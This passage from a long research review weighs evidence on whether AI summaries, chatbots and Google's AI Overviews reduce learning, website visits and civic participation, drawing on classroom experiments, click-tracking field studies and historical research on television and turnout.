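A smaller study has had far more publicity. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) had 54 people write essays in three sessions while scalp sensors recorded their brains' electrical activity (electroencephalography, or EEG). Eighteen wrote with ChatGPT, eighteen with a search engine and eighteen with no tools. Eighteen participants returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without tools and those who had written without tools used ChatGPT.

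The ChatGPT group had the weakest connections between brain areas, felt the least ownership of their essays and remembered them worst. According to a review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University, 83% of the ChatGPT users (15 of 18) could not quote from an essay they had just produced, compared with 11% (two of 18) in each of the other groups. When the ChatGPT users later wrote without help, their brain activity did not fully reach the level of people who had worked unaided from the start. Kosmyna and colleagues called this an accumulation of "cognitive debt".

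The most detailed criticism of the study by Kosmyna and colleagues is a comment by Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026). They calculated that a study of this design would need about 159 people to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. They aimed for a 95% chance of detecting the effect, which is stricter than the 80% many researchers accept, but the study's 54 people would be too few by most standards, and the 18 in the last session far too few. Kosmyna and colleagues also ran up to a thousand statistical tests on pairs of electrodes without explaining clearly how they corrected for the number of tests. With so many tests, some will look significant by chance.

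The brain results are also hard to interpret. The paper calls a connection "significant" if it was stronger in one group than in another, so the number of these connections doesn't measure how active anyone's brain was overall. In one frequency band, the count was higher for the ChatGPT group than for the people with no tools. Even a real drop in connectivity might reflect lower motivation or a change of strategy. In the final session, people wrote on topics they had already written about, and no comparison group kept the same tool, so familiarity with the topic could have affected their brain activity. Stanković and colleagues also found that the paper contradicts itself about which group quoted more accurately in that session.

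The small sample is less of a problem for the quoting result, since chance would almost never produce a gap of 15 to two. The meaning of the gap is less clear, because people who paste sentences a model wrote can't be expected to remember the wording and might still be able to explain the argument. Kosmyna and colleagues asked participants about their arguments but did not report the answers. The search engine group quoted as well as the people with no tools, which fits poorly with the idea that relying on any outside tool builds up a debt. It fits better with the generation effect, because the people who searched still wrote their own sentences.

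### Why the averages look better

Several meta-analyses, which average the results of many experiments, contrast with these two studies. Voinea and colleagues describe four from 2025, all of which found moderate to large gains in achievement among students who used language models. One large meta-analysis of 69 ChatGPT experiments found better academic performance with less mental effort, according to *Does ChatGPT enhance student learning?*, a summary from the University of Maine at Presque Isle.

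Wang and Fan reported one of the largest gains. According to their abstract, reprinted by the website Human Progress, ChatGPT improved learning performance by an average of 0.867 standard deviations across 51 studies, enough to put the average user ahead of about 80% of students who didn't use it. The journal retracted the paper in April 2026, so the figure should no longer count as evidence, though many people had already read and cited it.

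The other averages include experiments that may not show what students learned from using ChatGPT. Weidlich and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT in Education*, audited some of the experiments behind the 69-study meta-analysis. Only a small minority described exactly what students did with ChatGPT, gave the comparison group something sensible to do, and used a valid test of learning. According to Dong and Farrell's summary of the audit in *How AI Impacts Academic Thinking, Writing and Learning*, most studies relied on work done with ChatGPT's help, students' own reports, or tests given partway through. Some comparison groups had human tutors and others played video games.

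In the Turkish experiment, the plain chatbot raised practice scores by about 0.48 standard deviations and the guarded tutor raised them by about 1.26. A meta-analysis that included only these practice scores would record an average gain of 0.87, which happens to match Wang and Fan's figure. But on the exam, the same two chatbots had an average effect of about −0.10.

Researchers haven't shown that this accounts for most of the positive average. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, another meta-analysis, found that gains did not vary significantly with the kind of measurement or the length of the study. That counts somewhat against the idea that poor measures produced the gains, but studies using the same kind of test can differ in whether students had ChatGPT while taking it. Voinea and colleagues add that most of the pooled experiments lasted only weeks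 and had no follow-up test.

### Answers, explanations and questions

The Stanford review was stricter. In November 2026, Walker and colleagues reported that only 52 of the 1,686 papers in their collection gave strong evidence about cause and effect. Many of the rest, such as surveys and literature reviews, never set out to test it. But of the 868 papers added since their previous review, 201 were experiments or close substitutes, and only 32 of those met the standard. Most of the work on students took place in colleges, and they found no evidence yet on whether gains last beyond a few weeks.

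The review's main finding is that students tend to learn more when AI helps them understand something than when it does the work for them, though neither use helps consistently. The results vary less when AI does the work. The review describes an experiment by Barcaui in which 85 Brazilian business students prepared a presentation with either ChatGPT or ordinary study materials. The ChatGPT group spent 3.2 hours on it and the others spent 5.8. On a surprise test 45 days later, the ChatGPT group scored lower. They may have learned about as much per hour as the others but stopped sooner, which could also explain the results of the experiments that compared chatbots with web search.

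Rismanchian and colleagues found signs of the same thing outside any experiment, in 3.2 million answers on an online mathematics platform. After ChatGPT's release, older students spent less time on problems they could easily paste into a chatbot than on problems built around graphs. In supervised tests, their odds of solving the easily pasted problems fell by about 25% relative to the graph problems. A fall of that size would take a student from 70% of such problems right to about 64%. Other changes in the same period could have contributed only if they affected one type of problem and not the other.

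Studies of AI explanations have found better results. Contractor and Reyes had 211 American undergraduates learn about an unfamiliar technical subject and write an essay on it, with or without AI. The AI group knew more immediately afterward and still knew more a week later, when nobody had AI. Their gains lasted better if they had mainly asked for explanations than if they had the AI draft the essay. But the students chose how to use the AI, and the more careful ones may have asked for explanations. Blasco and Charisi avoided this problem in an experiment with secondary school students in Belgium and Spain. The students did better when a chatbot showed its reasoning step by step than when it gave only the solution.

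Chatbots that question students have produced the least predictable results. The Turkish tutor gave hints and prevented the loss, but students learned no more with it than with a textbook. Cao and colleagues found that American college students learned more when they immediately got the answer and an explanation than when a chatbot made them work through hints first. In a trial with nearly 7,000 American middle school students, a tutor that gave hints and explanations slowed practice and did not raise overall scores on a later test. Walker and colleagues suggest that the quality of the hints may matter more than the format, since teachers wrote the guidance for the Turkish tutor and a model wrote it for Cao's chatbot.

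Using AI for bare answers is therefore most likely to lower retention. An AI summary that tells a tenant only that the rent measure caps increases at 3% is a bare answer. One that also explains why newer buildings are exempt gives the tenant something to reason from, although the tenant still hasn't had to produce or recall anything.

### The comparison with calculators

People who think these worries will pass can point to research on pocket calculators, which found no general loss of skill. According to Voinea and colleagues, some of those studies, like the Turkish experiment, tested students without the tool they had practised with. These students gained little but lost nothing. Students who had calculators for both practice and exams did better at computation and problem-solving. The largest gains came when teachers designed lessons around the calculator instead of using it to check sums.

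Bastani and colleagues' students with the plain chatbot did lose something. One reason may be that, as Voinea and colleagues point out, a calculator leaves the user to set up the problem and interpret the result, while a chatbot can do both. Suppose a tenant pays $1,500 a month and wants to know the most the landlord can charge next year under a 3% cap. With a calculator, the tenant has to know to multiply by 1.03, and then has to ask whether the cap applies to the building. A chatbot can answer a question asked in ordinary words by saying that the rent can't go above $1,545. If the building is less than fifteen years old, the cap doesn't apply and that answer is wrong, but the tenant has skipped the step at which they might have found out.

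The comparison fits reading and synthesis even less well. A student can understand what division is for without doing long division by hand, so handing over the arithmetic leaves that understanding in place. But understanding an article is mostly deciding which of its points matter and how they connect, and a summary does that for the student. The comparison works better for single facts, such as the date of a vote.

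Calculators also reached children through teachers, who could decide when to allow them and adapt exams to them. An adult who reads a summary on a phone has nobody to do this, so the best results with calculators are the least likely to apply to AI summaries.

### From students to readers of public affairs

The classroom study closest to reading the news is an experiment by Kreijkes and colleagues, also in the Stanford review. They had 344 students in England, aged 14 and 15, study two passages with a chatbot, by taking notes, or with both. Students who took notes, with or without the chatbot, understood and remembered the passages better than those who used only the chatbot. Yet the students preferred the chatbot and thought it more helpful, which supports critics of AI summaries fairly directly. But the chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, an early model, and the study compared it with note-taking,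 which few adults do when they read about a ballot measure.

That difference limits how widely most of the classroom results apply. The Turkish students fell behind because they copied answers while their classmates solved problems. An adult who would otherwise have read nothing misses no practice by reading a summary, so any loss should fall mainly on keen readers.

Students and adults also want different things from an answer. The quickest way for a student to finish an assignment is to copy the answer without learning anything, while a tenant who asks what the rent measure does usually wants to know and has no reason to copy the reply. Contractor and Reyes's students, who used AI to learn something new, are a closer match for that tenant than the Turkish students with the plain chatbot, and they still had their advantage a week later. But an election campaign lasts much longer than a week,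 and the only long follow-up among these studies, Barcaui's, found a loss.

Adults are less likely than students to discover what they haven't retained. The Turkish students who had copied their answers took an exam the same day, and their marks could show them and their teachers that something had gone wrong. A voter who has forgotten half of a summary by polling day takes no such exam and may never find out what they forgot.

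## Whether a summary ends the search

A voter who reads a summary that leaves something out can still open the sources. Of the four statements that make up the substitution claim, the statement that a summary ends the search is the easiest to observe, because browsers record which pages people visit. A *zero-click search* ends without a visit to any result. Some are harmless, since a person who wanted the date of a vote may have seen it on the results page. People who study search call this "good abandonment", according to Lazuk (2026), in *Examining New Research*. Other people may stop because they wrongly think they know enough.

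### A rule for when to stop

A sensible reader opens another page when the expected gain is worth more than the effort:

open another page if q × v > c

Here q is the chance that the page would correct a mistake, v is the value of the correction to the reader, and c is the effort of finding and reading the page, with v and c measured in minutes. Suppose a tenant in an eight-year-old building reads a summary of the rent measure and thinks the cap protects them. They would give up 30 minutes to have a mistake about this corrected, and checking takes three minutes. They should open the measure if the chance that they are wrong is above 10%.

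Readers act on their own estimate of q, which may be wrong. The table also includes a tenant who only wants the date of the vote and would be harmed just as much by a mistake.

| Reader | Believed chance of a mistake | Actual chance | Believed gain (minutes) | Actual gain (minutes) | Opens another page? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges their knowledge correctly, asks about the cap | 30% | 30% | 9 | 9 | Yes |
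| Overrates their knowledge, asks about the cap | 5% | 30% | 1.5 | 9 | No |
| Judges their knowledge correctly, asks for the date | 5% | 5% | 1.5 | 1.5 | No |

The overconfident tenant saves three minutes of effort but gives up an expected gain worth nine minutes. The tenant who wanted the date was right to stop. Both tenants have the same browsing record, with one search and no website visits.

Researchers can't tell these two tenants apart with an experiment on clicks either. If they hid the summary, neither tenant would have an answer and both would open a page. Clicks would therefore rise sharply whether the searchers were sensible people looking up a date or overconfident tenants. To separate the two groups, researchers would have to find out what people knew when they stopped searching.

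### Hiding AI Overviews

The best evidence on clicks comes from a field experiment by the economists Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. They recruited 1,065 US adults who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer, and paid them to keep a browser extension installed for two weeks in early 2026. For 374 participants, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the space. For 396, it left Google unchanged. The other 295 got AI Mode, Google's conversational search, for every query. More than 95% of the first two groups noticed no change or weren't sure.

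Google triggered an overview on about 42% of searches. The extension recorded these searches even when it hid the overview, so Agarwal and Sen could compare those where the overview was shown with those where it was hidden. Searches that triggered no overview served as a check, since the extension changed nothing in them.

| | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Searches that triggered an overview** | | |
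| Clicks to websites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Zero-click searches | 72% | 54% |
| **Searches that did not** | | |
| Clicks to websites per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Zero-click searches | 50% | 47% |

These figures come from an April 2026 draft. In a June revision, *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience*, Agarwal and Sen report a 39.8% fall in clicks and a 34.5% rise in zero-click searches. According to the trade publication PPC Land, the revised averages are 0.37 clicks with overviews and 0.62 without, and the zero-click rates are 73% with overviews and 54% without.

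Of the affected searches, 54% ended without a visit when people saw no overview, compared with 73% when they saw one. If overviews never prompt a visit that wouldn't otherwise have happened, they account for 19 of every 73 zero-click searches in which they appear. Reports that quote only the 73% make the effect look about four times as large as it was.

The experiment also addresses an old doubt about browsing records, that Google may show overviews mainly for simple questions that wouldn't have led to clicks anyway. When the extension hid the overviews, people clicked almost as often after searches that would have shown one (0.61 times per search) as after other searches (0.66). The kind of question therefore explains little of the gap in clicks.

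People did not make up for the lost clicks by searching more. Those who saw overviews made about 98 searches in two weeks, and those who didn't made about five fewer, a difference well within the range of chance. Hiding the overviews led to 7.6 more website visits per person over the two weeks, roughly 15% of the visits that people who saw overviews made from Google.

After two weeks, the researchers swapped the two groups, and clicks again rose for the people who had lost their overviews. Sen told Seufert in *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks* that about 60% of participants still had the extension by then. The quick reversal suggests that overviews can change what people do on a page without months of habit change, but it can't show what years of use would do.

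### Feeling informed or just looking at the top

People may stop at a summary because it answered their question, or just because it was the first thing on the page. Hiding an overview at the top of the page raised clicks by 88%, while hiding one lower down made no difference. The first result gained about 40% of the recovered clicks, more than any other. Agarwal suggested to Seufert that people attend to whatever is in the most prominent spot and are equally happy to visit websites if an overview isn't there. But Google decides where each overview goes, so the searches with lower overviews may also differ in other ways.

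The stopping rule predicts that people who trust AI will stop sooner, since they think a mistake is less likely. The results give this some support. Hiding overviews added 0.27 clicks per search for people who had said they trusted AI-generated information and 0.19 for the rest, though chance could explain that difference. The gain was 0.28 for people comfortable with AI tools and 0.15 for others, a difference less likely to be due to chance. Overviews also reduced clicks more for people over 37 than for younger people.

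According to PPC Land, 71% of searches in the revised paper were for information, and hiding an overview on these added 0.26 clicks. Agarwal and Sen found no clear effect on searches for a particular website or for something to buy, but they had fewer of those. Overviews therefore mainly reduced clicks on the searches that could teach people something.

### The AI Mode group

The 295 people who got AI Mode clicked even less, 0.36 times per search compared with 0.53 for people using ordinary Google. They also gave lower ratings on five-point scales where ordinary Google users averaged about 4, by 1.14 points for satisfaction, 1.15 for the quality of information and 0.87 for how easily they found it.

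Many people in this group uninstalled the extension or added another one that forced Google to show plain web results. Those who stayed probably minded AI Mode least, so Agarwal and Sen treat the comparison as exploratory. The true drop in satisfaction was probably larger.

A second preregistered experiment, by Wang, Gleason and colleagues, found similar results with 1,100 people. Lazuk reports that removing Google's AI features raised the share of searches with a click by 8.8 percentage points, while AI Mode lowered it by 18.8. AI Mode users also reported less trust and satisfaction, complained of trouble reaching particular websites, and turned to other search engines more often.

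These results complicate the idea that people stop clicking because they feel informed. AI Mode users clicked least and had the lowest opinion of the information they got. In the stopping rule, AI Mode may have raised c, the effort of reaching another page, without making people surer of their answers. But the researchers imposed AI Mode on every search, even when someone only wanted to reach their bank's website, so people who choose it for a long question may feel differently.

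### Links and the end of a session

Developers often answer worries about summaries by pointing to the links beside them. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* reports that, in Pew's March 2025 records of 900 US adults, people clicked a cited source on about 1% of visits to pages with an overview. The true rate may be slightly higher, because the researchers matched only the first three sources. Agarwal and Sen found that such links produced about 8% of all clicks to websites on the affected searches, or about three clicks per 100 searches. Both click rates are far below the one in four people who clicked a link in Melumad and Yun's experiment, where participants had an assignment to complete.

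The Pew researchers also found that people ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with an overview and 16% of visits to pages without one. The difference remained after they controlled for the length and wording of the search and for each person's habits. It was smaller for searches that began with a question word, such as "how" or "why", perhaps because people often stop after such searches anyway.

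"Ending a session" here means leaving the browser for at least five seconds. That would include someone who gave up and someone who switched to a messaging app to tell a friend what they had found. Google also publicly dismissed the study's method and choice of searches as flawed. The later experiment supports the Pew finding on clicks, but it did not test whether overviews end sessions.

Summaries may be less likely to end the search when people are looking for sources. In *AI Overviews in Academic Search*, Schott, Silva and colleagues (2026) had 30 social scientists and students look for studies and datasets with two versions of an academic search engine. One version put an AI summary of the top five results above the list. People opened an average of 3.83 results with the summary and 4.67 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their satisfaction and their confidence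 in choosing what to explore were slightly, but not significantly, higher with the summary.

On topics they already knew, participants opened an average of 3.9 results with the summary and 5.8 without it. On topics the researchers chose, participants opened 3.8 with it and 3.4 without. Each average covers only about 15 people, so this is at most weak evidence that summaries end searches sooner when a subject feels familiar. The study also couldn't show when people would have stopped, because the moderator ended every session after ten minutes.

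### What equal satisfaction implies

At the end of Agarwal and Sen's experiment, people with and without overviews rated Google almost identically on overall satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding it. Radsch (2026), a media scholar who discussed the paper at a seminar, concludes in the commentary *No Cure Without Evidence?* that overviews give users nothing.

The result fits poorly with Google's promotion of overviews as a convenience. It also fits poorly with the simplest version of the substitution claim, in which a polished summary makes people feel better informed than they otherwise would. If that effect were strong, people who saw overviews would probably have rated the quality of Google's information higher.

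Critics can still make a weaker argument. People who saw overviews visited fewer pages and were no less satisfied. They may have learned less and been satisfied with that, which is close to what the critics fear, or they may have learned just as much from fewer visits. The ratings fit both possibilities, as they would for the two tenants who stopped searching, since both would have been content when they closed the page.

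The survey is a weak test for two further reasons. First, people rated Google as a whole after two weeks, and overviews changed whether they visited a website on only about eight searches in 100 (19% of the 41% that triggered one). Even a large difference on those searches could disappear in an overall rating. Agarwal acknowledged to Seufert that people might have forgotten small gains in convenience by then, though the drop in the AI Mode group shows that the ratings could register a big change. Second, the survey measured satisfaction rather than perceived knowledge, and someone can be pleased with Google and still feel that they know little about rent law.

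The experiment did not test what participants knew. *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*, the plan Agarwal and Sen (2026) registered beforehand, lists clicks, scrolling, time on pages and a survey of attitudes, but no quiz. A future version could easily add one. The extension already records what people search for, so an hour later it could occasionally ask them a factual question about the subject and how sure they are of their answer. If people without overviews answered better but were no surer, that would be evidence that overviews lead people to stop searching too soon.

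### Whether people read less

People can click on a page without reading it. If overviews replaced only visits in which people looked up one fact and left, they would lose little. Google has argued something similar, saying that the clicks websites still receive are of higher quality.

Agarwal and Sen tested this by comparing what people did after they clicked. If overviews had removed mainly quick visits, the remaining visits would have been longer on average. An invented example shows how noticeable the difference should be. Per 100 affected searches, people made 62 visits without overviews and 37 with them. Suppose a fifth of those 37 visits were very short, as were all 25 missing visits. Short visits would then make up 52% of the total without overviews and 20% with them.

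The researchers found no such gap. People in both groups were about equally likely to return to the results page or to leave a site within ten seconds, and they stayed about as long. The missing visits therefore seem to have involved as much reading as the rest. This is the best evidence that overviews reduce reading as well as clicking. It isn't conclusive, because a person can take a minute to find one fact on a cluttered page, and Agarwal and Sen note that time on a page is hard to measure. Their results also cover only visits that began with a Google search on a desktop computer, so they don't show whether people read more elsewhere.

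Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, compared English Wikipedia articles with the same articles in languages whose readers presumably weren't seeing overviews. They estimated that overviews reduced traffic to the English articles by about 15%. The effect on readers who saw overviews was probably larger, because only some readers of English Wikipedia live in the United States, where Google first introduced them. But the comparison wasn't randomised, so something else may have affected English-language traffic in the same period.

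An experiment at The Washington Post suggests otherwise. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 37,561 readers who used the newspaper's own search in October and early November 2024. All got the usual list of articles, and a random group also got an AI answer above it that cited up to five articles. Readers with AI answers opened 18% fewer articles per search but searched 29% more often, so they opened about 6% more articles in total. About 21% of searches ended the session in both groups, so the AI answers did not make readers more likely to stop searching.

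Lee and colleagues also report that readers with AI answers consumed 82% more information. That figure counts every displayed answer as consumed, even if nobody read it, so the 6% is the better guide to reading. They add that a person who searches without clicking could be either satisfied or disengaged.

The two experiments differ in ways that could explain their results. Someone searching a newspaper's archive has already decided to read news and has more of it at hand, while someone on Google may be checking a fact between other tasks. Casual users, now a quarter of news audiences, are more likely to see a summary on Google than in a newspaper's archive. Agarwal and Sen's figure of 7.6 lost visits is an average over everyone, and they did not report whether people who read a lot lost more visits than people who read little.

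## Whether feeling informed reduces civic action

The last part of the substitution claim is that people who feel informed do less as citizens than they otherwise would, though a person can stop reading too early and still vote or attend a public meeting. Researchers have studied this possibility for decades with television, newspapers and social media, but only recently with AI.

### Two routes from feeling to action

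A tenant who wants to do something about rents might read a summary of the rent measure a week before the city's public hearing on it, feel that reading the summary was doing something, and stay home. Lazarsfeld and Merton thought a clean conscience kept people inactive in this way, so this can be called "the conscience route."

Alternatively, the tenant may have thought rent law was too complicated to speak about in public, and the summary may give them the confidence to do so and lead them to go to the hearing. This would be an increase in *political efficacy*, the term political scientists use for the belief that one can understand and influence politics.

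Feeling informed could discourage or encourage civic action, even when a person knows little. A tenant whose summary of a rent cap left out the exemption for newer buildings might stay home satisfied, or might give a confident speech about a cap that doesn't cover their building.

Both routes can operate in one town, because they affect different people. The conscience route needs someone who already wants to help, and the confidence route needs someone who doubts their own ability. In this invented example, 100 tenants could speak at the hearing:

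| | Would speak without the summary | Would speak with it |
|---|---|---|
| 30 tenants who already care about rents | 10 | 7 |
| 70 tenants who think rent law is beyond them | 2 | 5 |
| All 100 | 12 | 12 |

The summary changes what six tenants do, but the number of speakers stays the same. An experiment that reported only the average would not show these changes, so researchers need to ask people beforehand how much they care and how capable they feel.

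### Television, newspapers and turnout

The best-known evidence that a new medium reduced civic action is Gentzkow's *Television and Voter Turnout* (2006). Some American cities got their first television station more than ten years after others, partly because the Second World War halted construction and the federal regulator froze new licences from 1948 to 1952. Signals also reached small rural counties around each city. Gentzkow could therefore compare similar counties that got television years apart.

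Television lowered turnout in midterm elections by about 2% per decade after it arrived, which accounts for half of the decline in midterm turnout since the 1950s. The estimated effect in presidential elections was smaller, about a quarter of the decline in turnout at those elections, and could be due to chance.

Gentzkow's explanation for this differs from Lazarsfeld and Merton's, though the result appears to support theirs. Television seems to have reduced turnout because people lost local information, not because feeling informed satisfied their conscience. Newspaper and radio use fell sharply where television arrived. In a 1952 survey of 1,899 people, those in counties with television were less able to name the candidates, especially for Congress. Gentzkow's viewers knew less than before, unlike Lazarsfeld and Merton's citizen, who knows a great deal and does nothing. Television's effect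 on turnout was also larger where one market covered many congressional districts and local stations had less time for each race.

Other media have increased political participation. Gentzkow cites research that found radio raised turnout in elections for state governor in the 1930s, and suggests this may be because people could listen while reading a newspaper. *The Impact of State Television on Voter Turnout* (2016) found that public television can also increase participation. It used the spread of television across Norway in the 1960s and 1970s, when geography largely determined which places got a signal first. Norway's state broadcaster may have given viewers more political coverage than American commercial stations did.

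The effect of AI summaries on turnout could depend on what they replace. Agarwal and Sen found that AI Overviews reduce visits to websites. If some of those visits would have been to a local news page that mentioned the hearing, tenants could lose the kind of information that Gentzkow's viewers lost. But people can also use a search page to get an answer about one city's rent measure, which a 1950s television station had little time to cover.

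The closest thing to a direct test of the 1948 argument is an experiment by Gerber, Karlan and Bergan. Before Virginia's 2005 election for governor, they randomly assigned people to receive a free subscription to *The Washington Post*, a free subscription to *The Washington Times*, or nothing, and then checked who voted. Neither paper affected political knowledge or turnout that year, but voting records gave some evidence that people who received a paper were more likely to vote in 2006. Lazarsfeld and Merton would have expected less participation. However, people who learned nothing measurable may not have felt any better informed either, so the experiment tests the effect of supplying news better than the effect of feeling informed.

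### Confidence, cynicism and token support

Jody Baumgartner and Jonathan Morris studied the feeling of being informed using *The Daily Show*, a satirical American news programme. They surveyed 732 students in August 2004, according to East Carolina University's *ECU researchers study effects of "Daily Show"*. Beforehand, a third watched an eight-minute clip of the programme, a third watched a segment of the CBS evening news, and the rest watched nothing. *The Daily Show Effect* (Baumgartner and Morris, 2006) reports that those who saw the comedy programme were more confident that they could understand politics. They were also more cynical about elections and the news media, and thought less of both presidential candidates.

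The students probably learned little from eight minutes of jokes, so their added confidence looks like the feeling of being informed that critics of AI summaries worry about. The jokes could have made them more or less likely to act, because confidence encourages people to take part and cynicism discourages them. The students were surveyed in August, so the study couldn't measure whether they voted in November.

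In *Overconfidence in Political Behavior* (2015), Pietro Ortoleva and Erik Snowberg found that overconfident people in a survey of more than 3,000 American adults were more likely to vote, held more extreme views and identified more strongly with a party. This fits the idea that confidence leads people to vote, but people who care a lot about politics might be both surer of their opinions and more likely to vote, without one causing the other.

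Experiments on charity have come closer to testing the conscience route. In *The Nature of Slacktivism* (2014), Kirk Kristofferson, Katherine White and John Peloza asked whether a token gesture, such as wearing a ribbon or joining a Facebook group, makes people more or less willing to give real help later. People who made the gesture in private later helped more than people who made it in public. The researchers argue that a public gesture can satisfy the wish to look good to others, while a private one leads people to act in line with their own values.

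Reading an AI summary is private, so by this reasoning it shouldn't reduce anyone's wish to help. The comparison is loose, though, because reading about a rent measure isn't a gesture of support for it. A tenant who posts the summary online with a comment about greedy landlords more closely resembles the people who made a public gesture.

Survey data suggest the opposite about public gestures. Parker (2019), in *The Impact of News Platform Selection on Political Participation*, a master's thesis based on 2016 Pew data, found that using most kinds of news source was associated with more political participation. Getting news from social media was associated with less, unless people also expressed political views online. But Parker compared different people, and those who post about politics are probably already more interested in it. Kristofferson and colleagues varied the gesture in experiments,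 so prior interest is a less likely explanation for their result.

### A campaign's worth of social media

*How social media creators shape mass politics* (Chmel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest recent test of whether better-informed people do more as citizens, a field experiment during the 2024 US election campaign. The researchers recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 and encouraged most of them to follow five new creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube from August to December. Some got progressive creators who mainly discuss politics, some got progressive-minded creators who rarely mention it, and some got creators who cover subjects such as food and travel. To make sure that people watched, the researchers offered some participants $20 for each quiz they passed, out of nine about the videos.

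Participants with the quiz payments knew more about politics afterwards than people who received no recommendations. This was true even of those who followed non-political creators, perhaps because they spent about 10% more time on social media. People who followed progressive creators also moved left on policy, and their donations shifted towards liberal causes and away from conservative ones by about 10 percentage points.

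Their participation did not change measurably, though Chmel and colleagues had predicted that it would rise. The researchers looked at voter registration, turnout, protests and other political activities, using official voting records for the 1,771 people who agreed to share them. They note that turnout in 2024 was the second highest since the 1960s, which left fewer people to mobilise.

The result doesn't favour either route. Participation should have fallen if knowing more about politics satisfied people's consciences, and risen if it made them feel more capable. Each quiz-paid group had only about 360 people, and the comparison group about 725. A simple comparison of groups that size would usually miss a change in turnout of less than about 8 percentage points, though the researchers' statistical adjustments would help detect smaller changes. The two routes could also have cancelled each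 other out, as they did among the 100 tenants.

Another group received an email and a text message every two weeks with five bullet points summarising the policy issues that some of the creators covered. These messages resemble an AI summary more closely than the videos do. The videos generally had larger effects on people's attitudes. Chmel and colleagues think that participants came to trust the creators in a way they didn't trust the sender of the messages. An AI summary has no such personality, so it may influence people less than a favourite creator would.

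### What chatbot users say about voting

Most of the evidence on AI and voting is self-reported. Luettgau and colleagues surveyed 2,499 UK adults in the four days after the July 2024 general election. As many as 13% of eligible voters had asked a chatbot for political information relevant to their choice. Among the chatbot users who answered the question, 60% felt no influence on their voting intentions. Of the other 40%, 79% felt encouraged to vote and 21% discouraged.

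Altogether, about 32% of these users felt encouraged and 8% felt discouraged. They made up at most 13% of the electorate, so at most about 4% of eligible voters felt encouraged and 1% discouraged. This supports the confidence route, but only weakly. People who ask a chatbot about an election are probably already interested in it, and the survey doesn't show how many would have voted anyway. Lazarsfeld and Merton also suspected that people don't notice the effect in themselves, in which case a survey would miss it.

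Critics of AI might cite another result from the German survey of internet users, which found that AI users with a weaker sense of duty to stay informed used AI more for political information (*Will News Find Them With Generative AI?*). A sense of duty one point lower on a five-point scale went with about a quarter of a point more AI use, after accounting for political interest, trust in the media and other characteristics. People with a stronger sense of duty used journalism more.

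This is a correlation from a single survey, and the cause could run in either direction. Using AI for news might weaken people's sense of duty, or people who feel little duty might prefer a source that takes less effort. The paper leans towards the second kind of explanation, suggesting that dutiful people prefer to seek out news themselves. If so, the result doesn't fit the conscience route well, because that route involves people who feel they ought to be doing something and use the summary to satisfy the feeling, whereas the heavier users felt less obligation to begin with.

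### What summaries do to intentions

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search results on one of four publicly debated health topics. Some pages had an AI summary that stressed benefits, some had one that stressed harms, and some had no summary. Participants then rated their attitude to the issue, how likely they were to take related actions, and their support for related policies. The table shows, in standard deviations, how people who saw each kind of summary differed from people who saw none.

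| | Summary stressing benefits | Summary stressing harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the issue | +0.25 | −0.27 |
| Intention to act | +0.09 (could be chance) | −0.21 |
| Support for related policies | +0.04 (could be chance) | −0.23 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that AI summaries moved intentions and policy support towards the summary's position. This was true when both kinds of summary were taken together, but only summaries about harms made a clear difference compared with no summary. Those summaries had more effect on both outcomes among people who trusted AI. Putting a summary at the top of the page instead of the middle made it more persuasive about the issue, but didn't clearly affect intentions or policy support.

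The experiment shows which way a summary can push people, but the substitution claim is about whether they act at all. A tenant who reads that rent caps can slow construction might vote against the measure, but would be as active as a neighbour who votes for it. The study also measured only intentions, and those concerned health topics. The same limit applies to the Croatian trial with breast cancer patients, in which readers of AI and human summaries did not differ significantly in whether they intended to follow the advice.

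Summaries might also reduce action by changing the tone of the news. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers* found that AI summaries contained less negativity, fear and anger than the articles they condensed. If anger helps get people to public hearings, calmer summaries could keep some of them at home without making them feel any better informed. But some people avoid the news because it upsets them, and they might read more if it were calmer. The paper leaves open how this affects engagement with news.

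### Feeling heard by the council

In *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government*, Yan, Krupnikov and colleagues (2026) built VoicesView, a tool that finds residents' comments at city council meetings and summarises them with a language model. Each statement in the summary links to the comment behind it, including the video. In autumn 2026, 72 residents of Ann Arbor and Seattle used the tool for a median of about seven minutes and answered the same questions beforehand and again two days later.

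The share who agreed that their voice is heard in local government decisions rose from 28% to 46%. The share who knew what their city lets people speak about in the comment period rose from 53% to 74%. Eighteen people went from a wrong or unsure answer to the right one, and three went the other way. Opinions on whether speakers can influence the council hardly changed, which the researchers had expected because the tool doesn't show how council members voted.

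Both routes could start from these results. Someone who knows the rule and feels heard has fewer reasons to stay away from a meeting, and Yan and colleagues suggest that better impressions of local politics may encourage people to take part. But the participants felt more heard without having spoken, after seeing other residents raise concerns they shared. A person in that position might decide that somebody is already taking care of the problem. The two routes lead to opposite predictions about whether the 46% are more or less likely to go to the next meeting.

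The study had no comparison group, so some of the change may have come from answering the questions twice. For example, someone unsure about the rule in the first survey could have looked it up before the second. Also, 72% of participants had at least a bachelor's degree and most were already active in their communities, so they are a poor guide to how tenants who have never heard of a comment period would respond.

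### Real petitions

The closest test of whether people take real civic action after using AI involved persuasion rather than summaries. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults. Some participants chatted for about seven minutes with a model that the researchers had told to persuade them to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Others chatted about something neutral. To sign, people had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive messages from the organisation behind the petition.

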